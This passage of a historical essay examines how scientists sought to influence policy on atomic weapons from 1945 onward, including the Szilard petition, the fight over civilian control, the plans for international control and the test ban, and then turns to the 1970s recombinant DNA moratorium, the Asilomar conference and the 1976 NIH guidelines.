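By July Szilard no longer expected to stop the attack. In the *Szilard petition, cover letter* (1945), he told colleagues that "however small the chance" of influencing events, scientists should go clearly on record against the bomb on moral grounds. He reminded them that many people blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest, although Germans who protested had risked their lives, whereas American scientists risked only their superiors' displeasure.

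Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed the first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), dated 3 July. They asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". They called the bomb a means for "the ruthless annihilation of cities" and compared American air raids on Japan with the German raids on England that Americans had condemned.

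Szilard noticed that hardly any chemists had signed his petition. When he asked why, they said the only question was whether fewer people would die if the bomb were used than if the war continued without it. Others said they would sign a milder version, so he rewrote the petition.

The final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), replaced the call for a ban with a request that Truman not use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, the signers wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard removed the passages about annihilating cities and the air raids. He added a warning that American cities would be in constant danger if rival powers acquired such weapons without any control.

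Seventy people signed the final version, about 19 of whom held posts as chemists. If Szilard was right that hardly any chemists had signed the first version, the milder wording attracted more chemists but lost some of the original signers. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and the physician J. J. Nickson signed the final version.

Counts of the signers differ because some writers include signers from other laboratories. Howard Gest, who signed at the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, later searched the National Archives. His paper *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* counts 67 signatures from Chicago, 67 on a separate Oak Ridge text and 18 on a petition dated 13 July, 152 in all. His Chicago figure is three lower than the number of names on the list. The Oak Ridge scientists went further than Szilard's final version by asking for a demonstration before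 any unrestricted use.

More people might have signed at Oak Ridge if the military had not stopped the petition from circulating there, on the grounds that it implied a usable bomb existed. Nobody at Los Alamos had the chance to sign, because Edward Teller had the petition but did not pass it round. Teller later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it by arguing that scientists had no business meddling in political pressure of that kind. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) quotes Teller as saying he was ashamed that he had listened. Gest cites the historian Martin Sherwin, who doubted that Teller had disagreed with Oppenheimer at all, and Teller's letter to Szilard at the time supports that doubt. Oppenheimer's advice was also hard to reconcile with his own conduct, since less than a month earlier he had signed the Panel's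 recommendation to use the bomb.

### How the petition missed Truman

Szilard wanted to bypass the Army, but Franck and others insisted on official channels. He gave the petition to Compton on 19 July. Compton sent it on 24 July to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the project's district engineer, who forwarded it to Groves the next day. Groves kept it for a week. On 1 August a messenger delivered it to Stimson's office, where an assistant put it in the secret file.

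Truman was abroad until after Hiroshima. The museum writes that Stimson was still in Europe too, but Gest gives his return date as 30 July, in which case the staff could have shown him the petition. In 1946 R. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, explained that they had not sent it on because the "proper authorities" had already settled the question and the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel. But the Panel had told the committee that it disagreed with the scientists who wanted a demonstration.

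### The poll at the Met Lab

Compton also asked Farrington Daniels, who had become director of the Met Lab, to find out what its scientists thought. About two-thirds of those Daniels asked took part, and he reported 150 votes. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, listed these choices:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing about a prompt surrender with the fewest American casualties | 23 | 15% |
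| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Make no military use of the bomb, but demonstrate it publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

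Nobody defined a "military demonstration in Japan". It could mean an attack on a military base, a bomb on an empty area or the destruction of one city before others. Nichols counted it as support for military use, so he added the 46 percent who chose it to the 15 percent who chose the option above it. He told Groves that the scientists' papers "generally support the present plans". In 1960 *U.S. News and World Report* added the same 46 percent to the 26 percent who chose the option below it and concluded that 72 percent had wanted a demonstration first.

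The wording gives Nichols some support, because the next option was an "experimental" demonstration rather than a "military" one. Compton, who had supplied the questions, also wrote that he preferred the most popular option. A month earlier he had joined the Panel in rejecting any alternative to direct military use, and he may have seen no conflict between the two positions. But the 69 people who voted for that option chose to give Japan another chance to surrender before "full use", which the plan did not include. Only 13 percent opposed any military use during the war.

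It is unclear whether the scientists voted before or after the Trinity test. Atomic Archive's text of Daniels's memorandum gives the date as Thursday 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) places the poll before the test, which would fit Thursday 12 July.

### Where each attempt failed

The attempts of 1944 and 1945 failed at different links in the chain from delivery to persuasion to effect.

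| Attempt | Did it arrive? | Did it persuade? | Main reason it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr to Roosevelt | Yes | Perhaps briefly | Roosevelt joined Churchill in rejecting the plan |
| Bohr to Churchill | Yes | No | Churchill opposed it |
| Szilard to Roosevelt | No | – | Roosevelt died |
| Szilard to Byrnes | Yes | No | Byrnes saw the bomb as an advantage over the Soviet Union |
| Franck Report to Stimson | It reached his office | No | The committee had already decided, and the Panel disagreed with Franck |
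| Szilard's petition to Truman | No | – | Groves delayed it and Stimson's staff filed it |

Scientists had more access to political leaders than the story of the petition suggests. Bohr spoke to Roosevelt and Churchill, and Szilard spoke to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State, but neither scientist persuaded the men he met.

Disagreement among the scientists made persuasion harder. An official who doubted Franck could ask the Panel's four physicists, three of them Nobel laureates, and get the opposite answer. The chemists' objection and Teller's refusal to circulate the petition show that the division went well beyond the Panel. Groves's secrecy rules hid some of the dissent but didn't cause the disagreement.

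By June 1945 timing had also become an obstacle. Groves had told Truman in April that "the target is and was always expected to be Japan". Anyone who objected after 1 June had to get a recommendation reversed, which was harder than helping to shape one, as Bush would have had to do in September 1944.

### Would delivery have made a difference?

Even if Groves had sent the petition straight to Potsdam, it would have had little chance of changing Truman's mind, judging by the experience of Ralph Bard, the undersecretary of the Navy. Bard sat on the Interim Committee and came to disagree with its advice to attack without warning. He resigned on 1 July and then met Truman, according to an account that Gest quotes. Bard argued that the naval blockade had made an invasion unnecessary. Truman assured Bard that he had thought carefully about the invasion, and the plans did not change. Truman later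 told his aide Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough, although by then he had good reason to present himself as having weighed everything.

The petitioners had also asked that the United States not use the bomb unless Japan had been given detailed surrender terms and refused them, and the government could claim to have met that condition. On 26 July the United States, Britain and China published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan's government publicly dismissed them. The terms did not mention the atomic bomb or promise that Japan could keep its emperor, so Szilard could have answered that they were not detailed enough. But Truman could have read the petition, agreed with it and still approved the attack.

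Historians disagree about whether Truman actually decided to use the bomb. Burr reports that Gar Alperovitz and Sherwin think he made a real choice. Barton Bernstein thinks he never questioned the assumption that the United States would use it, and Robert Norris describes his decision as one "not to override previous plans".

Wellerstein (2025) makes the best case for delivery in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, arguing that Truman believed the target would be purely military. According to a review in Publishers Weekly, his evidence includes Stimson's notes of his briefings, which contain no indication that he told Truman civilians would die, and a sample announcement given to Truman that named the target as "Nagasaki Naval Base". If Wellerstein is right, the scientists knew something Truman did not, and telling him might have mattered more than any moral argument.

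But Szilard's final petition would have been a poor way to inform Truman, because Szilard, in making it milder, had removed every reference to destroying Japanese cities. Truman would have learned more from the first version, which Szilard never submitted, or from the Franck Report, which refers to the "wholesale destruction of civilian life".

### What became of the documents

After Hiroshima, Szilard told the Army he was going to publish the petition. Groves had it classified as secret again. An intelligence officer told Szilard that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project that could have slowed its work. The petition remained secret until the late 1950s, so it played no part in the first public debates about the bomb.

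The Franck Report came out much sooner. In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify it, as part of the scientists' campaign for civilian control of atomic energy, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed it that May. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report*, compared the published text with the original and found that Army censors had removed political passages as well as technical ones. They had inked out one sentence so heavily that he could only partly read it. As far as he could tell, the authors feared that an early surprise attack would make other nations see the United States as "a nascent Germany".

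Yoshida and von Hippel call the published report "the seminal document on nuclear arms control". The officer who passed on Rabinowitch's request had guessed that the scientists wanted to show they had recognized the political problems before anyone dropped a bomb. Publication let them prove this to a public that was ready to listen. According to the museum, the committee's members later formed the core of the group that founded the *Bulletin*.

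Officials may have punished some petitioners for signing. On 4 July 1945, while the first version was circulating, Groves wrote to Lindemann in Britain seeking evidence against Szilard, as *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* documents. He never found enough to act on. Less famous signers had less protection. Army files contain two later lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the dates they left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. Few signers worked on weapons after the war, some because they could not get security clearance and others because they no longer wanted to.

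## What scientists achieved after Hiroshima

Physicists who could not discuss their work outside the project in July 1945 were giving radio talks and lobbying Congress by October. This change is the best evidence for the view that scientists gain influence only after a technology has been shown to work.

### The "only after" argument

The view rests on an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. To persuade a government, scientists need standing, an audience and the freedom to speak.
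2. Before a public demonstration they lack at least one of these, because the danger is secret or sounds far-fetched.
3. A public demonstration gives them all three.
4. So their influence begins with the demonstration.

The second premise is too strong if it covers every kind of influence. Physicists censored their own journals in 1940 without having the government's attention, and Bohr met two heads of government in 1944.

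The third premise fits the autumn of 1945 well. The news commentator Baukhage, in *Scientists for Unhampered Freedom in Research Work*, wrote that the Hiroshima bomb had led the Senate to vote money for a national research foundation. He reasoned that scientists had too few votes for a lobby to have done it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, quote the historian Jessica Wang, who counted some thirty scientists who went to Washington that autumn and built influence "in excess of their numbers".

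Even if every premise were true, the argument would show only when scientists can begin to have influence, not how much they will have. A demonstration also alarms rivals. Stalin sped up his bomb programme in the same month that American scientists gained their audience.

### The fight over the May–Johnson bill

The scientists first campaigned against a bill on postwar atomic energy that officials had begun drafting before Hiroshima. The Interim Committee, which had advised on using the bomb, worked on it with War Department lawyers. On 3 October, 58 days after Hiroshima, Truman asked Congress to pass it quickly. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson sponsored the bill.

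The bill would have given a new commission sole custody of uranium, plants, patents and technical information. Military officers could have held its two most powerful posts, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Scientists who broke its security rules could have faced ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

Senior scientists mostly accepted the bill. Bush and Conant testified for it, and Atomic Archive reports that Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found it acceptable, with some misgivings. The main opposition came from the Met Lab and Oak Ridge, where scientists had signed petitions in July. They had tolerated military control of research during the war, but they wanted to exchange results freely again in peacetime.

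May held one day of hearings, on 9 October, and heard mainly from the bill's supporters. Szilard and others went to Washington to demand more hearings. They met members of Congress and won support from groups as different as the Farm Bureau, the League of Women Voters and the Congress of Industrial Organizations. The scientists' new federation had a small office and one secretary. In Chicago, a law professor, Edward Levi, helped them, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

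May relented and held a second day of hearings on 18 October. Szilard testified with Herbert Anderson, who had withheld his thesis in 1940 at Szilard's urging. They warned that the bill would keep young scientists out of the field. Senator Arthur Vandenberg delayed the bill in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support. The physicist Edward Condon advised Senator Brien McMahon's committee during weeks of hearings, and in December McMahon introduced a replacement bill.

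Truman signed McMahon's bill as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The act put five full-time civilian commissioners in charge of atomic research and production, and set up one committee of outside advisers and another to represent the military. Although Groves had opposed civilian custody of the weapons, the commission would also hold them unless the president ordered it to hand them over.

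The scientists had much less success on secrecy. The National WWII Museum credits them with relaxing the restrictions on sharing knowledge, but the Act made nearly all information about atomic weapons and their materials secret unless the commission released it. It also allowed the death penalty for passing on such information with intent to harm the United States. According to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (The President and the Bomb), the first version of McMahon's bill represented the project scientists' views. But in February 1946 newspapers reported that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets, and the public began to favour a stronger military role. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Truman then refused for a time to support civilian control.

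This is the best case for the "only after" view, since President Truman dropped a bill he had publicly backed. But the scientists had help from Vandenberg, who had his own objections, and from John Snyder, a senior official who gave Truman a critical analysis of the bill.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

Many of the same scientists wanted an international agreement to prevent an arms race. James Byrnes, who had rejected Szilard's advice in May 1945, helped their plan reach the top of the US government. As secretary of state, Byrnes found that the bomb was not making the Soviet Union easier to deal with. In December he took up a plan by Vannevar Bush for countries to first share scientific information, then accept inspections, and finally turn bombs to peaceful uses. The Soviet government agreed to create a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

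In January 1946 Byrnes asked Dean Acheson, his undersecretary, to chair a committee on American policy. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Byrnes did this partly to keep the subject in the State Department and away from Congress. Acheson's committee appointed a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. Oppenheimer, the board's nuclear physicist, taught the other members how atomic energy worked and then drafted most of their report.

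The board thought inspectors alone could not stop countries cheating. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. The authority would spread these plants among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would recognize the danger at once and still have plants of their own. The board argued in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that the American monopoly could not last, and that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years.

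In less than a year, scientists had gone from seeking appointments with officials to writing a government proposal. But the proposal contained a technical mistake. Oppenheimer hoped that adding other isotopes to reactor fuel would make it useless for bombs, so that countries could safely run their own power plants. Groves and some scientists soon objected, correctly, that this "denaturing" was unreliable.

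### How the plan changed

On 17 March 1946, the day Acheson sent Byrnes the report, Truman asked the financier Bernard Baruch to negotiate at the United Nations. Truman wanted someone Congress trusted. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, so he revised the plan. Williams (2005) calls the revised plan revolutionary. When Baruch presented it on 14 June, he told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a very different plan.

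| Question | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would control the dangerous work? | An international authority would own the mines and plants | The authority would own or manage dangerous plants, but private companies could mine and refine uranium | Countries would promise not to make or use bombs, and a UN committee would check |
| What would happen to violators? | The report did not say | They would face swift punishment, which no country could veto | Each country's own laws would set penalties, and the veto would remain |
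| When would the United States give up its bombs? | Last, on a timetable the countries would negotiate | Last, after a survey of Soviet resources | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, saw why the Soviet Union would object to the order of steps in Baruch's plan. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its progress and of its uranium. The plan asked it to disclose both its progress and its uranium before the United States gave up anything important. Baruch concentrated on the veto instead, although critics pointed out that countries would not need the Security Council's permission to respond to a broken treaty.

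At the end of December the UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 it had no realistic chance of adoption, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

### Why the opportunity closed

Zaidi and Dafoe give reasons why officials took such a radical plan seriously. People expected any future major war to destroy whole cities. The last war had discredited ordinary politics, governments were already creating new international bodies, and highly prestigious scientists backed the plan.

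Most of the support for international control lasted less than a year. Some powerful officials had backed it mainly because it was popular, or because they could blame the Soviet Union if talks failed. The spy reports came in February and March 1946, along with a dispute over Soviet troops in Iran and a warning from the American diplomat George Kennan that the Soviet Union was bent on expansion. By mid-1946, Truman had lost interest.

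Secrecy also continued to limit what scientists could argue. From November 1945 Groves usually said the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. Many scientists rightly expected it to take only a few years, but Groves could dismiss critics by pointing out that they had not seen his secret information.

Public attention did not produce a clear demand either. In polls from September 1945, about 70 percent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, but 90 percent thought the country could not keep it for long. Even prominent scientists could not count on access to the president. After meeting Oppenheimer that October, Truman called him a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him at a distance.

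The campaign for civilian control took scientists' time from the larger campaign for international control. The historian Barton Bernstein found that in 1946 American scientists gave far more thought and energy to civilian control than to analysing their government's international plans. By mid-1947 even Oppenheimer was asking the United States to withdraw from the international negotiations.

### Was international control doomed from the start?

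Soviet records support the view that no plan could have succeeded. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko as saying forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies without outside interference. The Department of Energy calls the UN discussions a "debate in name only", and neither government would change its basic position.

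Inspection was a deeper problem. An agreement was possible only if Stalin would allow enough inspection to reassure the Americans, who wanted enough access to find any secret bomb factory. Stalin feared that the same access would show them what to attack, so he would probably have allowed far less than they needed. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that there were several sufficient causes. They doubt that better policymaking would have helped, and think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945.

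Soviet scientists also had some influence, but mainly on how their government presented its position. In October 1946 the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn warned his superiors that they seemed to oppose any kind of verification. Within weeks Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but he did not slow his bomb programme.

Most of this evidence comes from after Hiroshima, so it cannot show whether Stalin would have answered Bohr's private approach differently in 1944. If Hiroshima made Stalin determined to have a bomb, then the bombing gave scientists an audience but also made their main request impossible to achieve. If he would have refused in 1944 as well, acting earlier would have made no difference. In either case, acting after Hiroshima was not enough to win that request.

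A later agreement suggests another reason waiting can help. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other, which gave them a shared interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb. By then, though, both had large arsenals.

### The advice against a hydrogen bomb

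The Atomic Energy Act had given scientists an official role advising the government, and in 1949 they used it to oppose the hydrogen bomb. This weapon uses a fission explosion to make light nuclei fuse, and it can be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August, some physicists and officials wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb.

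The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether the United States should make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. In late October 1949, all eight members present advised against it, although they thought such an effort had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the bomb should never be produced. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to renounce it too. The committee recommended more work on fission bombs instead.

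Most of the commissioners agreed with the committee. Teller and Lawrence lobbied for the bomb, as did Senator McMahon, who had sponsored the law that created the commission. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. The committee's scientists had persuaded the agency they advised but not the president, who had to consider what would happen if only the Soviet Union had the weapon.

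The committee had to give its advice in secret, but publicity did not help much either. Days after Truman's announcement, twelve prominent physicists, including Hans Bethe, publicly asked the government to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first, and it made no such promise. A defender of the "only after" view could still reply that nobody had yet demonstrated a hydrogen bomb.

The advice against building the hydrogen bomb probably did not delay it, because Teller's 1949 design did not work, and he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one only in 1951. Oppenheimer dropped his opposition when he saw the new design. The United States tested a device on 1 November 1952, according to the Department of Energy, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb three years later.

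### Pauling's petition and the test ban

Fallout from hydrogen bomb tests was a danger that scientists could measure in people's bodies. In March 1954 an American test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific was more than twice as powerful as its designers expected. It spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. Researchers also found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in milk and children's teeth.

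In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling, with help from Condon and the biologist Barry Commoner, drafted an appeal for an international agreement to stop all nuclear tests. They argued that every test exposed people all over the world to more radiation, and that a ban could be a first step towards disarmament. In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations the names of more than 9,000 scientists who had signed it. Unlike Szilard's petition of 1945, the appeal was public, and its signers came from dozens of countries.

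The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing later that year, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon followed. In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the superpowers close to war, the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty achieved much of what Linus Pauling wanted for public health, since fallout soon declined, but it did little for disarmament. Governments could still test underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China did not sign, and both later tested in the atmosphere.

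Inspection again helps explain which part succeeded. Countries could detect explosions in the air from far away, partly with methods American scientists had helped develop in the late 1940s, so *a* was low. The Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet soil to tell small underground tests from earthquakes. The two sides could not agree on how many visits to allow, so they left underground tests out of the ban.

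Nobody can say how much Linus Pauling's petition against nuclear testing contributed to the 1963 test ban treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and many parents who had never heard of Pauling were worried about fallout in milk. Scientists also disagreed in public, with Edward Teller arguing that tests were necessary and that fallout did little harm. But scientists supplied the evidence that made fallout a political issue.

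### What scientists could change

After 1945, American scientists influenced who ran atomic research and where governments tested bombs, but had little influence over whether governments built them. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, and much of that growth happened under the civilian commission the scientists had fought for.

All four campaigns came after Hiroshima, so timing cannot explain this difference. Civilian control needed only American consent and did not require the country to give up a weapon. The test ban needed Soviet consent, but both sides could verify it from a distance and keep improving their arsenals. International control would have required each government to trust a rival with its security. The advisers of 1949 did not make their advice depend on a treaty, but to follow it Truman would have had to accept the risk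 that only the Soviet Union would build the hydrogen bomb.

### How much depended on work before August 1945

After Hiroshima, the scientists largely repeated arguments that some of them had made before the bomb was used. Alice Kimball Smith (1965), in *A peril and a hope*, her history of their movement, lists the main points: no country could keep a monopoly, there was no effective defence, and an arms race would probably destroy civilization. Franck's committee had made much the same case in June 1945, and other Met Lab scientists had warned of an arms race in a report of November 1944.

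The government's plans also drew on earlier advice. Bush and Conant had advised Stimson in 1944, and Bush developed that advice into the plan that Byrnes took up in December 1945. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* notes that officials had given little thought to atomic energy after the war. The few people who had already worked out a policy therefore had an advantage once everyone needed one.

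The Chicago and Oak Ridge networks mattered most in the fight over the May–Johnson bill, because there was so little time to organize. Scientists who had argued over petitions in July already knew who shared their views. Los Alamos scientists also organized within weeks of the bombing and joined the opposition to the bill, even though nobody had circulated Szilard's petition there, so such preparation was not essential everywhere.

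The test ban owed much less to wartime work. The case for it rested on fallout measurements that scientists made in the 1950s, although the push for a ban also drew on organizations and people from the earlier campaign, including Condon.

Without the wartime debates, the scientists would probably still have organized once the bomb was public, but more slowly. May had planned to finish his hearings six days after Truman sent Congress the bill. If the scientists had needed another month to organize, Congress might have passed the bill before they arrived in Washington.

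## Pausing and setting safety rules: recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1982

The biologists who worried about recombinant DNA had an advantage over the atomic scientists, because the dangerous experiments were their own and they had to persuade only one another to stop. Between 1971 and 1976 they went from one postponed experiment to an international pause and then to detailed safety rules, years before anyone sold a medicine made with the technique.

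### The experiment Berg postponed

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus, to see whether the virus could carry them into animal cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz wanted to put the virus's DNA into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a common laboratory bacterium, to see whether the bacteria would copy it. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and many strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut.

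Mertz described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. It alarmed Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, who telephoned Berg on 28 June. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Pollack objected to putting the genes into "a bug that grows in your gut". He later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

Pollack had no evidence that SV40 caused cancer in people. Millions of people had received early polio vaccine that contained the virus. In January 1973, about 100 scientists reviewed the evidence at a meeting Berg had organized and found no sign of extra cancers among the recipients. But nobody knew what the virus's genes might do inside a gut bacterium.

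Berg asked other scientists for their opinions, and that autumn he told Pollack he would postpone putting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*. His group still joined the DNA in a test tube and published the result in 1972. He had given up the step that worried people before anyone had shown it would work.

Berg's decision did not stop others from pursuing the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up. By early 1974 scientists were asking for plasmids to do such experiments, according to Time's *Doomsday*, and Berg recalled being "really shocked".

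Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), tried to control materials instead. He had hybrid viruses that contained SV40 genes and could reproduce on their own, and he wanted to share them only with people who would take precautions. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure and the new director of Cold Spring Harbor, listed ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. Lewis sent samples, but he also persuaded NIH to make outside researchers sign an agreement before they received such viruses. Fredrickson notes that a number of these researchers broke the agreement.

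### From a half-hour discussion to a moratorium

Joining DNA soon became much easier. In 1972 Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme, EcoRI, that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends. Any two pieces cut with it will stick together, whatever organisms they came from. In June 1973 Boyer told a private scientific meeting, the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, how he and Stanley Cohen had used the enzyme to join two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics. Someone in the audience remarked that they could now combine any DNA.

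That afternoon two researchers asked the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. The chairs found half an hour the next morning, after many people had left. Those still present voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government. The chairs then sent a draft to everyone who had registered. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) reports strong support for sending the letter but only a slim majority for publishing it. In a surviving version, Singer and Soll (1973) warned that some hybrid molecules were "potentially hazardous to both laboratory workers and the public", and asked the Academy to set up a committee.

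The Academy chose Berg to lead it. He met a few colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. Some wanted a broad moratorium, while others thought even suggesting one would infringe on scientists' freedom to choose their own experiments. They settled on a narrow one. Eleven scientists signed the public letter that July, including Watson, Cohen and Boyer. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

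- Type 1 covered making new plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, when those bacteria did not already have it. It also covered plasmids with combinations of resistance to useful antibiotics that did not exist in nature.
- Type 2 covered joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid or the DNA of another virus.

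The committee asked only that scientists "carefully weigh" plans to put animal DNA into plasmids or into phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Animal DNA often contains sequences like those of tumour viruses, but the experiments were so varied that the committee could not agree to stop them all.

The signers admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. They asked NIH to set up a committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early in 1975, so scientists knew that their colleagues would review the pause within months.

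Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". That would be surprising if each laboratory had decided independently. If 100 laboratories could have done the experiments and each had a 1 percent chance of going ahead, the formula for the unilateralist's curse gives a 63 percent chance that at least one would have. Either each laboratory's chance was much lower than 1 percent, or the laboratories strongly influenced one another. But the moratorium had no inspectors, so someone could have broken it undetected.

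### The Asilomar conference

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Peterson counts 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. Berg chose the scientists, and the journalists agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

The conference organizers kept biological warfare and wider social questions off the programme. Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely by themselves, but participants did not formally discuss it.

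The participants disagreed widely even about safety. A working group on plasmids proposed dividing experiments into six classes and banning the most dangerous. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked which of the group's members had handled bacteria that could cause one, and they admitted they had too little experience. Watson, who had signed the July letter, called for an end to the moratorium. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Lewis refused to endorse the animal virus group's first report because he thought such experiments should wait for safer methods.

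Berg later recalled that the debate shifted when people suggested giving each type of experiment its own risk estimate and matching safety rules, so participants no longer had to choose between stopping all the work and allowing all of it. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, also persuaded many of them that they could breed weakened bacteria, plasmids and phages that would not survive outside the laboratory. Some phage specialists worked late into Tuesday night and by morning had a design for a safer phage.

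Lawyers spoke to the conference on Wednesday evening. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained how a court might hold scientists liable for injuries caused by their experiments, even if they had not been negligent. He added that the US secretary of labor might have the final say over their rules, because laboratories were workplaces. Fredrickson, who used tape recordings of the conference and interviews with participants, writes that this strengthened the scientists' resolve to agree among themselves.

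The organizers worked through the night on a statement. On Thursday morning Brenner pressed for a vote on ending the pause and letting work proceed with appropriate safeguards, and an overwhelming majority agreed. Shortly before lunch Berg called a vote on the whole statement, although it was still changing and Cohen protested that he had not seen the final wording. Only four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, Watson and the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg.

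The published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), set out four levels of risk, from minimal to high, with stricter precautions at each higher level. It recommended deferring the most dangerous experiments because no existing laboratory could contain them safely enough. It also called for precautions to be stricter at the start and to change as people learned more.

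### The NIH guidelines of 1976

The day after the conference, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. It then spent the rest of the year turning the statement into detailed guidelines. Many scientists thought its summer draft was weaker than what they had agreed at Asilomar. Berg criticized it, and 48 biologists at a Cold Spring Harbor workshop signed a joint protest. The committee tightened the draft in December.

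Donald Fredrickson, who became NIH's director in July 1975 and later wrote the history of Asilomar, thought the public should be consulted too. He held a public meeting in February 1976, and on 23 June he issued the guidelines, which were stricter than the Asilomar statement.

The guidelines combined physical containment, which keeps organisms inside the laboratory, with biological containment, which makes them unlikely to survive if they get out. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains that the two protect against each other's failures. There were four physical levels:

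| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard practice in a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | P1, plus safety cabinets for work likely to release droplets into the air |
| P3 | P2, plus lower air pressure than in the rest of the building, so that air flows inward |
| P4 | An isolated laboratory where scientists work through gloves built into airtight cabinets |

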